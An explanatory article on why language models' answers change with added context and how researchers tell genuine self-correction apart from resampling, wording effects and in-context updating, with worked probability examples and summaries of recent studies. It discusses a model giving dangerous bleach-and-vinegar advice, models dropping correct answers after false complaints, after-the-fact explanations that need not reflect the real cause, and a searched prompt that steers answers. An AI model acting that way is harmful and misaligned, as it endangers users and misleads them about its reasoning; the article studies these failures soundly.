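# Why language models' answers change with added context, and when a change is self-correction

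## How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Software picks one of the probable words, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Because the calculation starts from the text, changing the text can change the answer. A user who rewords a question, adds a detail, objects to a reply or reports that the reply caused harm gives the network a different input, so the next answer may differ from the last. Self-correction, in the strict sense, means that a model replaces a wrong answer because it has detected what is wrong with it. A change from a wrong answer to a right one is sometimes self-correction, but it can also have other causes, and telling them apart takes some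 knowledge of how the model works.

### Tokens and their probabilities

Before a language model's network runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with a number. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that keeps "beautiful" whole but splits the name of the Dutch city Leiden into "Lei" and "den".

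The context is all the text in front of the model before it writes the next token: instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or search results, and whatever part of the answer it has already written. For a given context the network returns one number for every token in its vocabulary,

p(next token | all earlier tokens),

where the bar means "given". Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". In their simplified version "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the software picks "all", the context becomes "So long and thanks for all", the network runs again, and "the" now gets 0.77. Nothing inside the network changed between the two steps. Different text went in and different probabilities came out, which is all that the word "conditioning"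 means.

A language model turns a context into probabilities using its weights, a long list of numbers set during training. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta has published, has about 405 billion of them.

The network outputs only probabilities, so a separate rule chooses the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same model and context produce the same string every time. Jurafsky and Martin explain that chatbots generally avoid greedy decoding because its text is generic and repetitive. Chatbots instead sample, which means the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In this example, it would draw "all" about 44 times in a hundred and "that" about 8 times.

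Most systems also adjust those chances with a setting called temperature. The network's raw output is a score u for each token, and the software divides the scores by the temperature τ before it converts them into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / (sum of exp(uⱼ/τ) over all tokens j).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10, the four candidates are almost equally likely.

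An answer is usually longer than one token, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the previous ones already in place:

p(answer | context) = p(token 1 | context) × p(token 2 | context, token 1) × p(token 3 | context, tokens 1 and 2) × …

For "all the", that is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Over a few hundred tokens the product becomes tiny, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the multiplication into addition. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and all other values are negative, with more probable answers closer to zero. Longer answers tend to score lower because they have more factors, so answers of different lengths are hard to compare. The probability is also for an exact string of tokens, so "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" have separate probabilities even though anyone would count them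 as the same answer.

### One question in two contexts

The following example and its numbers are invented. Someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and wants only the name of the city. The tokenizer splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra" and keeps "Sydney" whole. Given the question alone, "Can" has a probability of 0.75. Once "Can" is in the context, "berra" has a probability of 0.96, so the probability of "Canberra" is 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.72. "Sydney" has a probability of 0.24, and all other outputs share the remaining 0.04.

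Now the person adds one sentence to the question: "A friend of mine says it is Sydney." The probability of "Can" drops to 0.40, and the probability of "Sydney" rises to 0.57. The probability of "berra" after "Can" is 0.95.

| Answer | Question alone: probability | Log-probability | With the added sentence: probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 0.72 | −0.33 | 0.38 | −0.97 |
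| Sydney (wrong) | 0.24 | −1.43 | 0.57 | −0.56 |
| Anything else | 0.04 | | 0.05 | |

"Canberra" was initially three times as probable as "Sydney" but became the less probable of the two. Under greedy decoding, the answer changes from "Canberra" to "Sydney" every time anyone repeats the comparison.

Sampling makes the effect of the added sentence harder to see. If a person asks the plain question in one fresh conversation and the question with the friend's misleading remark in another, the chance of getting Canberra first and Sydney second is 0.72 × 0.57, or about 41%. But a person who asks the plain question both times will see the same switch about 17% of the time (0.72 × 0.24). In about 9% of cases (0.24 × 0.38), the plain question gets the wrong answer and the longer one gets the right answer, so to somebody who saw only that pair, it would look as if the friend's remark had helped.

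The model does the same arithmetic whether the added sentence is true or false. A line from an atlas would also shift the probabilities, presumably in the other direction. Added text can be useful even when it is wrong. Users often put a few worked examples before a question, and Jurafsky and Martin report that examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's performance. Their explanation is that the examples mostly show the task and the expected form of the output.

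### A chat is one growing text

A chat with a language model is a single document that keeps getting longer. The software starts with the operator's instructions (the system prompt), adds the user's first message, and inserts markers that show where each party's text begins. The model continues that document. When the user replies, the software appends the reply and gives the model the whole transcript again, which is why the model seems to remember earlier exchanges.

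Jurafsky and Martin give an example in which a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The context is 29 tokens long, and most of those tokens belong to instructions and markers that the user never typed. The system prompt in this example is only two sentences long, while the one for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens. The network processes the context and gives "Charles" as a probable next token. The software chooses a token, appends it to the context and repeats the process until the model generates a special token that ends the response.

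Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as a memory-less function that takes a prompt, returns an answer and retains nothing of the exchange. A chatbot can refer back to an earlier remark only because the software supplies that remark again. The model's own replies are therefore part of the input to its later replies, and a mistake in the second turn is still in the input when the model produces the fifth. How that mistake affects the later answer has to be tested by experiment.

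Tool use works the same way. A model with access to a search engine generates tokens that spell out a search command. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the transcript, and the model continues from the longer transcript.

Adding material to a prompt does not change the model's weights. When the material improves the model's performance, researchers call this in-context learning. The name can mislead, because learning usually means a lasting change. Here, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, only the context and the temporary activity in the network change. The improvement ends with the conversation, and the material has to be supplied again in the next one. If a chat product's memory feature works by saving notes and inserting them into later contexts, the notes are stored outside the model and its weights still do not change.

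### What post-training changes

Everything so far would hold for a model trained only to predict text. Training begins with this kind of prediction, in a stage called pretraining, where the network processes up to trillions of tokens of text. At each position, the training program computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make that number smaller. The context in pretraining always contains the original text, even where the network's prediction was wrong. The model has to continue from its own output only when it generates text.

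The result is a base model, which continues documents rather than answering questions. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early work on GPT models. One prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. The other was a request to translate "The small dog" into French, and the model continued the sentence in English, with the dog crossing the road. Both outputs are reasonable continuations of the text.

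Post-training is all the training that follows. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model still predicts tokens, but the training text consists of instructions paired with good responses. Only the model's predictions of the response tokens are used to adjust its weights. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, from a course on post-training, shows the effect with the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Instead of only filling in the name, the post-trained model Tülu 3 405B writes a complete reply, which states that George W. Bush was president and gives the dates of his two terms. The lecture adds that base and post-trained models differ less than they did in the early days, because developers now put more varied material into the earlier stages of training too.

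Preference training comes next. The training data pair each prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better, and the algorithm raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the other. The judgement applies to the whole response, whereas pretraining scores each token separately. The response judged better can also be false. One pair in a well-known dataset concerns whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected response is a simple yes. The chosen response includes an admission of not really knowing, followed by the false claim that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies.

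For mathematics and programming, developers can replace such opinions with a program that checks whether the model's answer matches the correct one or its code works. The result becomes a reward. In one common method, described by van Duijn and colleagues, the model produces several solutions to the same problem, and training favours those that scored above the rest.

A post-trained model still emits one token at a time, from probabilities that depend on the context, but further training has changed what those probabilities reflect. In a base model, 0.72 for "Canberra" is roughly an estimate of how text like this tends to continue. In a post-trained model, it also reflects which responses people preferred and which solutions passed the check. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a web page that accompanies a book about AI, gives the example of a dirty joke.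 A chatbot may well be able to predict that the joke ends in a swear word, yet finish it differently because its training discouraged swearing. The example is an illustration rather than an experiment, but the page's description of training agrees with the textbooks. This matters for the argument that a text predictor cannot correct itself, because current models have been trained on more than prediction.

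### Reasoning text

Current models usually write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Users once had to prompt models to do this by including worked examples, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Training on problems with checkable answers has since made this the default.

A school arithmetic problem in Jurafsky and Martin shows why intermediate steps matter. A man feeds the birds half a cup of seed every morning and half a cup every afternoon in December, January and February. How much seed does he need? The written solution adds 31, 31 and 28 to get 90 days, adds the two half cups to get one cup a day, and concludes that he needs 90 cups. When a model writes such a solution, "90 days" and "1 cup per day" are already in the context when it reaches the final number, so the right number is easy to predict. Without those steps, the network would have to get from the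 question to the number directly.

Many products hide this text or show only a summary, but it is still context for the answer that follows. The probability of an answer therefore depends on the routes that lead to it:

p(answer | question) = sum, over all possible reasoning texts, of p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | question, reasoning).

In practice, the model samples one reasoning text and bases its answer on it. A different token chosen by chance early on can lead to different reasoning and a different answer, even when each line of reasoning almost completely determines its answer. So a model may look quite certain of its answer once it has finished reasoning and still give a different one on the next attempt.

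### Three ways for an answer to differ

If a model gives one answer on Monday and another on Tuesday, the simplest explanation is that the second was another random draw with the same weights and context. This is common enough that researchers account for it in their measurements. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a score called Pass@K, for which a model gets K attempts at a problem, often 5, 10 or 100, and evaluators check whether any is correct.

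An answer can also change because the context was different. The user may have typed something new, or the change may be somewhere the user does not look, such as a revised system prompt, a saved note or new search results.

The remaining possibility is that the weights are different. The developer may have trained the model further or put a new model behind the same product name. Monday's chat did not itself change the weights, though something from it could in principle reach them if the company later trains on its users' conversations.

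These causes can act together. Typing "Are you sure?" changes the context but not the weights, and unless the system decodes greedily, the new answer also involves a new random draw.

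## What distinguishes a changed answer from a corrected one

An answer can change because of a new draw, a new context or new weights, but knowing the cause is not enough to determine whether the change was a correction. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Can I mix bleach and vinegar to get mould off my tiles?" and the model says yes. This advice is dangerous because bleach gives off chlorine gas when mixed with an acid such as vinegar. Later the user writes, "We tried that and my sister ended up in hospital. Is it really OK to mix them?" The model replies that nobody should ever mix the two.

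Five different things could have produced that reversal, and the transcript would look the same in every case.

The second reply may have been just another random sample. If the model warns against the mixture in 80% of conversations, the first reply came from the other 20%, and a second try would probably have included the warning whatever the user had written.

Another possible explanation is prompt sensitivity, where changing a question's wording or format changes the answer even though the meaning stays the same. "Is it really OK" may produce warnings more often than "Can I", whether or not the prompt includes the sentence about the hospital.

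In-context updating means that the model revises its answer because the context now contains new information, in this case a report that someone was hurt. The information does not have to justify the revision, so the model might also withdraw good advice after the same report.

To self-correct in the strict sense, the model also has to detect the actual problem with its first reply, which is that vinegar is an acid. The user's report may help because it is external feedback, or information about an answer that comes from outside the model. Correcting an answer without any such information about whether or where it erred is called intrinsic self-correction. But the user has reported only that something went wrong. The sister could have slipped on the wet tiles, so the model would still have to work out that the mixture was at fault.

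Finally, learning is a change that lasts beyond the conversation and carries over to new cases. If the model had learned, it would give next week's users the safe answer and would also warn them about mixing bleach with an acidic toilet cleaner. An ordinary chat does not change the model's weights, so it cannot produce learning by itself.

### The arithmetic of apparent correction

Random draws alone can turn many wrong answers into right ones. If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly on 40% of independent draws, it gets 40 right and 60 wrong on the first pass, on average. If a tester asks all 100 again, the model on average correctly answers 24 of the 60 questions it had missed (40%) and misses 24 of the 40 it had answered correctly (60%).

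| | Right the second time | Wrong the second time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right the first time | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Wrong the first time | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A tester who re-asks only the 60 failed questions sees 24 answers become correct but misses the correct answers that would have become wrong on a second try. The score seems to rise from 40 to 64. A third round on the remaining 36 failures would add about 14 more, and after ten rounds the score would pass 99 even though the model had learned nothing.

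The gains and losses would balance even if some questions were harder than others. If p is the chance of a right answer to a particular question, the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is (1 − p) × p, which equals the chance of the reverse, p × (1 − p). So if a tester re-asks every question and finds many more gains than losses, redrawing is probably not the only cause.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general formula:

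change in accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × recovery rate − accuracy × harm rate.

The recovery rate is the share of incorrect answers that become correct, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers that become incorrect. In the example, the net change in accuracy is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

The recovery rate, the share of wrong answers a model fixes, doesn't by itself show whether revision made the model more accurate. Zhang had 29 models revise their own answers. Llama 3.1 8B, on school arithmetic, and Llama 3.1 70B, on yes-or-no questions about a passage, both fixed 35% of their wrong answers, so re-asking only the questions they got wrong would have made them look equally successful. The 8B model started with only 230 of 1,319 answers right and lost 44 of those, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points overall. The 70B model started with 2,921 of 3,270 right. It fixed 122 wrong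 answers but changed 159 right ones to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

Equal gains and losses do not prove that chance caused the changes, either. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero, which in principle removes the random draw. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reconsidered its answers to a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, 12.75% of all the answers went from wrong to right and 13.25% went from right to wrong. The new prompt most likely caused the changes in both directions. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, the same model changed 17.9% of all the answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

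### Tests that separate the explanations

The resampling baseline is the success rate from asking the original question again, with the same number of attempts and no mention of the failure. If revised answers do no better than this, random draws are enough to explain them. For the bleach question, a tester would ask it in a hundred new conversations and count how many answers contain a warning. If 80 did, the mention of the sister's accident would explain little of why the warning appeared.

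The comparison group's exact conditions matter. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, compared repeated attempts with and without feedback. On olympiad mathematics, models gained 36.9 points with the best feedback and 20.7 without any. But the models without feedback could still see their failed attempts, so they were retrying without guidance rather than drawing fresh answers. The procedure also stopped as soon as an answer was right, so, as with the tester who re-asks only failures, a model could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

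Placebo feedback resembles real feedback but gives no information about whether the answer was wrong. For example, the user might write, "We tried that, and the same day my sister ended up in hospital with appendicitis. Is it really OK to mix them?" This message keeps the tone and the word "hospital" but removes the apparent link to the cleaning advice. If the model reverses itself as often as it does when the feedback links the harm to the advice, the evidence of harm was probably not the reason.

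In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) used both a placebo and blind resampling to test small code-writing models. One kind of prompt contained a failed program and facts about what happened when it ran. The placebo kept the program, the layout and the number of bullet points, but replaced the facts with generic remarks. A difference in results between the two suggests that the facts mattered, and a comparison with fresh attempts shows whether giving the model the failed program and the facts works better than starting over. İşcan did not match the exact length of the prompts, so length could still explain part of a difference.

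Testers can also supply false feedback. Suppose the model gives sound advice, such as scrubbing the tiles with baking soda and water, and the user reports the same trip to hospital. If the model withdraws good advice as readily as bad, it is responding to the complaint rather than to a mistake. Testers need to count both kinds of withdrawal over many questions, because one conversation is not enough to establish this. The two may be related. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that, when replies were short, internal activity that separated corrected wrong answers from uncorrected ones also helped to predict which right answers a model would abandon.

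A model can abandon wrong answers more often than right ones without detecting any errors. If it answers a question correctly 90% of the time, resampling alone will replace a wrong answer with the right one 90% of the time, but will replace a right answer only 10% of the time. The false-feedback test therefore needs the resampling baseline for comparison.

What if the model leaves a mistake standing? It may not know any better, or it may know and not apply what it knows. One way to find out is to attribute the same mistake to someone else. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. Tsui then calculated

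blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

If a model reached the right answer in 80% of cases after the user's error and in 28% after its own, its blind spot would be 65%, because 28 is 65% lower than 80. The average blind spot across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. A lack of knowledge cannot explain that gap, because the same models corrected the same errors when they came from the user.

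But Tsui had planted those errors. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and not corrected. When these were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar test in which the wrong claim stayed identical to the byte and only its label changed. In ten of twelve settings, the most effective outside label (a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory) raised the rate of explicit correction by between 23 and 93 percentage points. Two details make the result harder to read. The relabelled claim was an extra copy, added to the one already in the model's reasoning, and in the one case where the researchers separated the effects, setting the copy apart and relabelling it each accounted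 for some of the rise. They also counted only replies that named the error and rejected it. Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error at all, so the absence of an "I was wrong" does not mean the absence of a correction. (Presumably its presence doesn't guarantee one.)

The last two tests concern learning. To see whether a change lasts, the tester opens a new conversation with no saved notes and asks the original question again, without the added context. If the unsafe advice comes back as often as before, the model has learned nothing from the accident, though it may still have corrected itself in the earlier conversation.

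To test transfer, the tester asks about a new case where the same reason applies, such as mixing bleach with an acidic toilet cleaner. The model might have warned against this mixture anyway, so the tester also asks the same question in a conversation that doesn't mention the sister. A harmless case, such as diluting bleach with water, helps check whether the model has merely started warning against everything. Good results within the same conversation would suggest that the model has picked up the reason and is not just repeating its new verdict on vinegar. The improvement would count as learning only if it also appeared in a new conversation.

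### The twenty-questions thought experiment

All of this assumes that the model had an answer to revise. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of twenty questions to cast doubt on a version of that assumption. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier replies. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well.

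A player who had settled on an object at the start would not do this. On their account, the model generates each reply to be consistent with the earlier ones, so the range of possible objects shrinks as the game goes on, but no object is the secret until the model names it. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version in which students rewind the game and see the same history lead to different objects.

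Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this idea on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". After that reply, every run had the same context and weights, so no run could contain a choice that another lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers over all ten. When the prompt itself stated the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. Shkolnikov calls the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed "deferred commitment".

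Another check needs no replay. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate runs whether it was each of those numbers. If a model had picked a number and answered honestly, its probabilities of saying "yes" would add up to 1. For seven of the 17 models they added up to 0, because the models answered "no" for every number.

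The same researchers had GPT-4o compare a secret object with other things, up to 250 times per game, and it contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. It still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, so the lack of a fixed object cannot explain most of the failures.

The twenty questions example has fairly limited implications for correction. Many objects can fit the answers in that game, but a model asked for the capital of France will say "Paris" nearly every time. In that sense, it has a stable answer before it writes anything. Once the bleach advice is in the transcript, the model certainly has an answer to revise.

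A model may also settle on an answer shortly before stating it. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write a few lines of working before a yes-or-no verdict, and calculated the probability of each verdict at every token. In the main tests, the model's preference became stable an average of 17 to 31 tokens before it stated the verdict. This preference matched the verdict the model then gave, even when that verdict was wrong.

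The thought experiment casts more doubt on the reasons a model gives afterwards. Suppose it explains, "I overlooked that vinegar is an acid." The model generates this sentence from a context that already includes the accident, and the first answer may not have come from any such oversight. Shkolnikov found the same order of events with secret choices, where the models' explanations followed whichever choice random sampling had already put into the transcript.

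Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could record its object in a monologue that the user does not see. Its later answers can then depend on that object, provided that the monologue stays in the context. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model needs some private record of this kind. Suppose that two words both fit everything visible so far in a game of Hangman, and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. A model that reads only the visible transcript has the same reply probabilities whichever word is supposed to be the secret, so it cannot guarantee the right reply for both.

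The researchers copied each game into several branches after four turns. They asked for the secret word in one branch and proposed candidate words in the others. With only the visible text, four models confirmed their own word and no other in 2% to 12% of games. When the software kept their hidden reasoning from turn to turn, they did so in 82% to 98% of games. A similar game, in which the model played a patient with a secret illness, was harder, and one model succeeded in only 16% of games even with its reasoning kept.

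Baldelli and colleagues point out that standard chat interfaces discard hidden reasoning between turns. If the reasoning is gone by the time the user mentions the hospital, the model cannot search it for the faulty step. It can only work out what is wrong from the advice itself. That would still be self-correction, but any explanation of how the mistake happened would be a guess.

### Would people pass these tests?

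People would also fail some of these tests. They answer the same survey question differently when someone rewords it, miss typos in their own writing that they would spot in a colleague's, and come up with confident reasons for their choices after making them.

This is a good objection to some uses of the tests. If missing their own typing errors does not show that people cannot correct themselves, a blind spot of 64.5% does not show that a model cannot. The context-removal test has a similar limit. Someone with severe amnesia can find and fix a mistake and not remember it the next day, so forgetting is evidence against learning but not against self-correction.

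The resampling baseline, the placebo and the false-feedback test remain valid despite the objection, because they classify a particular change of answer, whether a person or a model made it. A person who gives up right answers as readily as wrong ones is not correcting anything on that occasion either. Removing the context and trying a new case also remain valid as tests of learning. People often pass these tests, but a model with unchanged weights and no saved notes cannot.

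In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers and five models answer the same questions twice. The second time, they could see their first answer but received no new information. On four-option mathematics questions, the crowdworkers' average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 percentage points. The models still revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models detected errors, although sampling a new answer can also produce large ratios.

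The researchers then told the models which answers were wrong. Random guessing among the three remaining options would correct 33% of them. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41%, but Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17%, so being told that an answer was wrong was far from enough for those two to fix it. These are older models, though Tao and colleagues report the same general pattern for two from the GPT-5 series. The instructions may also have encouraged unnecessary changes, since they presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked whether to agree or disagree. In a separate film review rating task, every model did worse on the second pass, and a more neutral instruction reduced the decline.

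## Changes of wording and irrelevant details

When a user rewords a question after a bad answer, the model may give a better answer without having detected any mistake. Prompt sensitivity, in which the wording alone changes the answer, can therefore look like self-correction.

### Why wording has an effect

During pretraining, a network learns to predict what comes next from any clue in the text, and wording provides many. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, but the second is more common in medical writing, so technical language is more likely to follow it. Post-training makes some small differences even more important, since adding "in French" to a request should change the whole response. The training text doesn't mark which differences a model should ignore, so the model has to learn this from examples, and presumably does so imperfectly.

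Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* that a prompt also indicates what kind of problem the model has to solve. They gave small models the same pairs of sentences with different instructions. Some instructions drew attention to whether one sentence supported the other, and some to whether one contradicted the other. The models' judgements changed with the instructions.

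Word order can affect a model's answer even when it gives no information about the task. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" with the names in both orders. They also asked for each river's length separately, to find out what the models knew. For most of the small and mid-sized models, the order of the names affected accuracy more than whether the model's own figures gave the right answer. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in one position as when it was in the other. The largest models, with 32 billion weights, relied more on their own figures, and step-by-step reasoning increased this reliance in models of every size.

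### Close calls

A small shift in the probabilities matters most when two answers are nearly tied. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, A and B. The log-odds of A, or its margin over B, is

m = ln(p(A) / p(B)), so that p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

A margin of zero is a tie. If a new wording lowers the margin by 0.3, the result depends on where it started:

| Margin before | A to B before | Margin after | A to B after |
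|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% to 45% | −0.1 | 47.5% to 52.5% |
| 3 | 95% to 5% | 2.7 | 94% to 6% |

With greedy decoding, the model in the first row always answers A to the old wording and B to the new one. With sampling, the same shift is very hard to detect. If a tester tries each wording once, the two answers will differ about 50.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% if the tester tries the old wording twice. Measuring the shift properly would take several hundred runs of each wording.

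Moral dilemmas may be a real example of near-ties. The review article *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had shown. These reversals would be unsurprising if the models had been close to undecided.

When a model reasons before it answers, it may choose between two almost equally likely options early in its reasoning. A small change of wording can change that choice, so the final answer can depend on the wording even when it is much more probable than the alternatives by the end of the reasoning.

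### Inside the network

As a network processes text, it represents each position as a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and each layer of the network changes those numbers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treated the log-probability of the right next token as a function of the hidden state. They then used a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line:

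change in log p ≈ g · Δh.

Here Δh is the difference between the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning. The gradient g measures how quickly log p changes as each number in the hidden state changes. As far as the approximation holds, the change in log p is at most the length of g times the length of Δh, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 small models, the largest with 4 billion weights, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. By contrast, an image classifier moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its stages. The language models apparently did not merge different wordings of a question into one internal form, so the wordings were not guaranteed to get the same answer.

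The change can still be small when its upper limit is high. If Δh is at right angles to g, the approximation gives no change, however long Δh is. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled every image vector to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 can only come from unscaled vectors. Better evidence for their account is that, within each model family, models with higher limits also tended to score higher on a separate measure of prompt sensitivity.

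With open-ended instructions, typing errors moved the hidden state most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation marks, and replacing words with synonyms moved it least. According to Liu and Chu, this is because a typo changes how the tokenizer splits a word, so the network receives different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, split a model's score into contributions from combinations of words. Their score v is the log-odds of the right answer against everything else. They masked the words of a question in every possible combination and recorded v each time. For two words, the interaction is

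I = v(both words) − v(first word only) − v(second word only) + v(neither word).

In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together push the model towards the meaning "beginner". Larger groups of words interact in the same way. Adding all the interactions to the score with every word masked gives exactly the original score.

Qin and colleagues applied this to 50 open models and five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. When a new template changed the answer, about half of the strong interactions switched sign, and at most 6.8% stayed roughly the same. When the answer did not change, most of the strong interactions still switched sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Two identical answers are therefore weak evidence that the model arrived at them in the same way. The internal changes may have cancelled out or been too small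 to overcome the margin.

This decomposition works for any function, so it does not prove that the network itself uses these units. Interactions among many words were the least stable. This is partly to be expected, because the formula for an interaction among ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, and small changes in each can accumulate.

Larger models were steadier than smaller ones from the same series, and almost all instruction-tuned models were steadier than their base versions. A single worked example in the prompt also made a considerable difference. Even the steadiest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27 on a scale from 0 (no internal change) to 2, and the least steady scored 1.75.

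### Testing different prompts

Earlier researchers had found that formatting alone could change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some tasks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed just one character. They put worked examples before each question and separated the examples with one of 30 characters, such as a comma, a hash sign or a line break. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the models scored as follows:

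| Model | Worst character | Best character | Average over all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 52.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8% | 60.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.5% | 65.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2% | 80.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 78.6% | 69.3% |

The gap between the best and worst of 30 separator characters overstates the effect of an ordinary change. GPT-4o's 33.0%, with a question mark as the separator, was an outlier. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the open models' gaps were only about 2 to 10 points. When Su and colleagues added a line that named the separator, Qwen2.5 7B's average on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. The model probably did worse without that line partly because it could not tell where one example ended and the next began.

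A prompt can also affect the answers when it has nothing to do with the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a model write candidate instructions about things like tone, ritual or persona, and filtered out any that contained words related to the task. Over three further rounds, they kept the five most successful candidates and had the model write variations on them. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks with the winning prompts, compared with 59.8% with a standard prompt to reason step by step. The two smallest models gained little or nothing.

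The same kind of search could find prompts for other purposes. One set of prompts never mentioned the first option but made Qwen3.5-27B choose it on 99.7% of questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. A direct order to choose the first option worked 92.2% of the time.

These prompts were found by a search, so their effect may be very different from that of a typical irrelevant sentence. Prompts that worked for one model and benchmark usually did badly elsewhere. Some of the improvement may also have come from the format of the answers. With standard prompts, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 18% to 34% of the problems in one mathematics test, which is suspiciously low for a 2026 model. The scoring program may have missed some right answers, or the model may have run out of space. On GPQA, near-gibberish prompts that kept little more than instructions on answer format did as well as readable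 ones.

Repeating a prompt does not show whether its wording influenced the answer. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on 127 genes and asked them to choose the 20 most promising for further study. At temperature zero, each model gave nearly the same list in all ten runs of a prompt. Between two versions of the prompt, Claude's lists were identical, but GPT-5.2's had 17 genes in common and Gemini 3's only 3.

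Riasat describes the two versions as semantically equivalent, but they contained different rules. One instructed the models to use both the size of each gene's effect and its statistical significance, while the other instructed them to rank mainly by size and use significance only to break ties. A model that follows instructions should change its list if the two rules favour different genes, so the change is at least partly in-context updating. Claude's consistency doesn't guarantee quality either, since in another ranking task it returned 20 names that were not in the table. The experiment does show that ten matching answers at temperature zero are little evidence that the answer is right or that it would stay the same under a different prompt.

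### How much comes from the scoring

Some of the measured sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A program that looks for an exact string may reject "It is Canberra" when the answer key has "Canberra". Another common method compares the probabilities of fixed strings, such as "A" and "B", without letting the model write a reply. If a new template makes the model more likely to begin with "(1)" or a full sentence, its score can fall even though its answer is the same.

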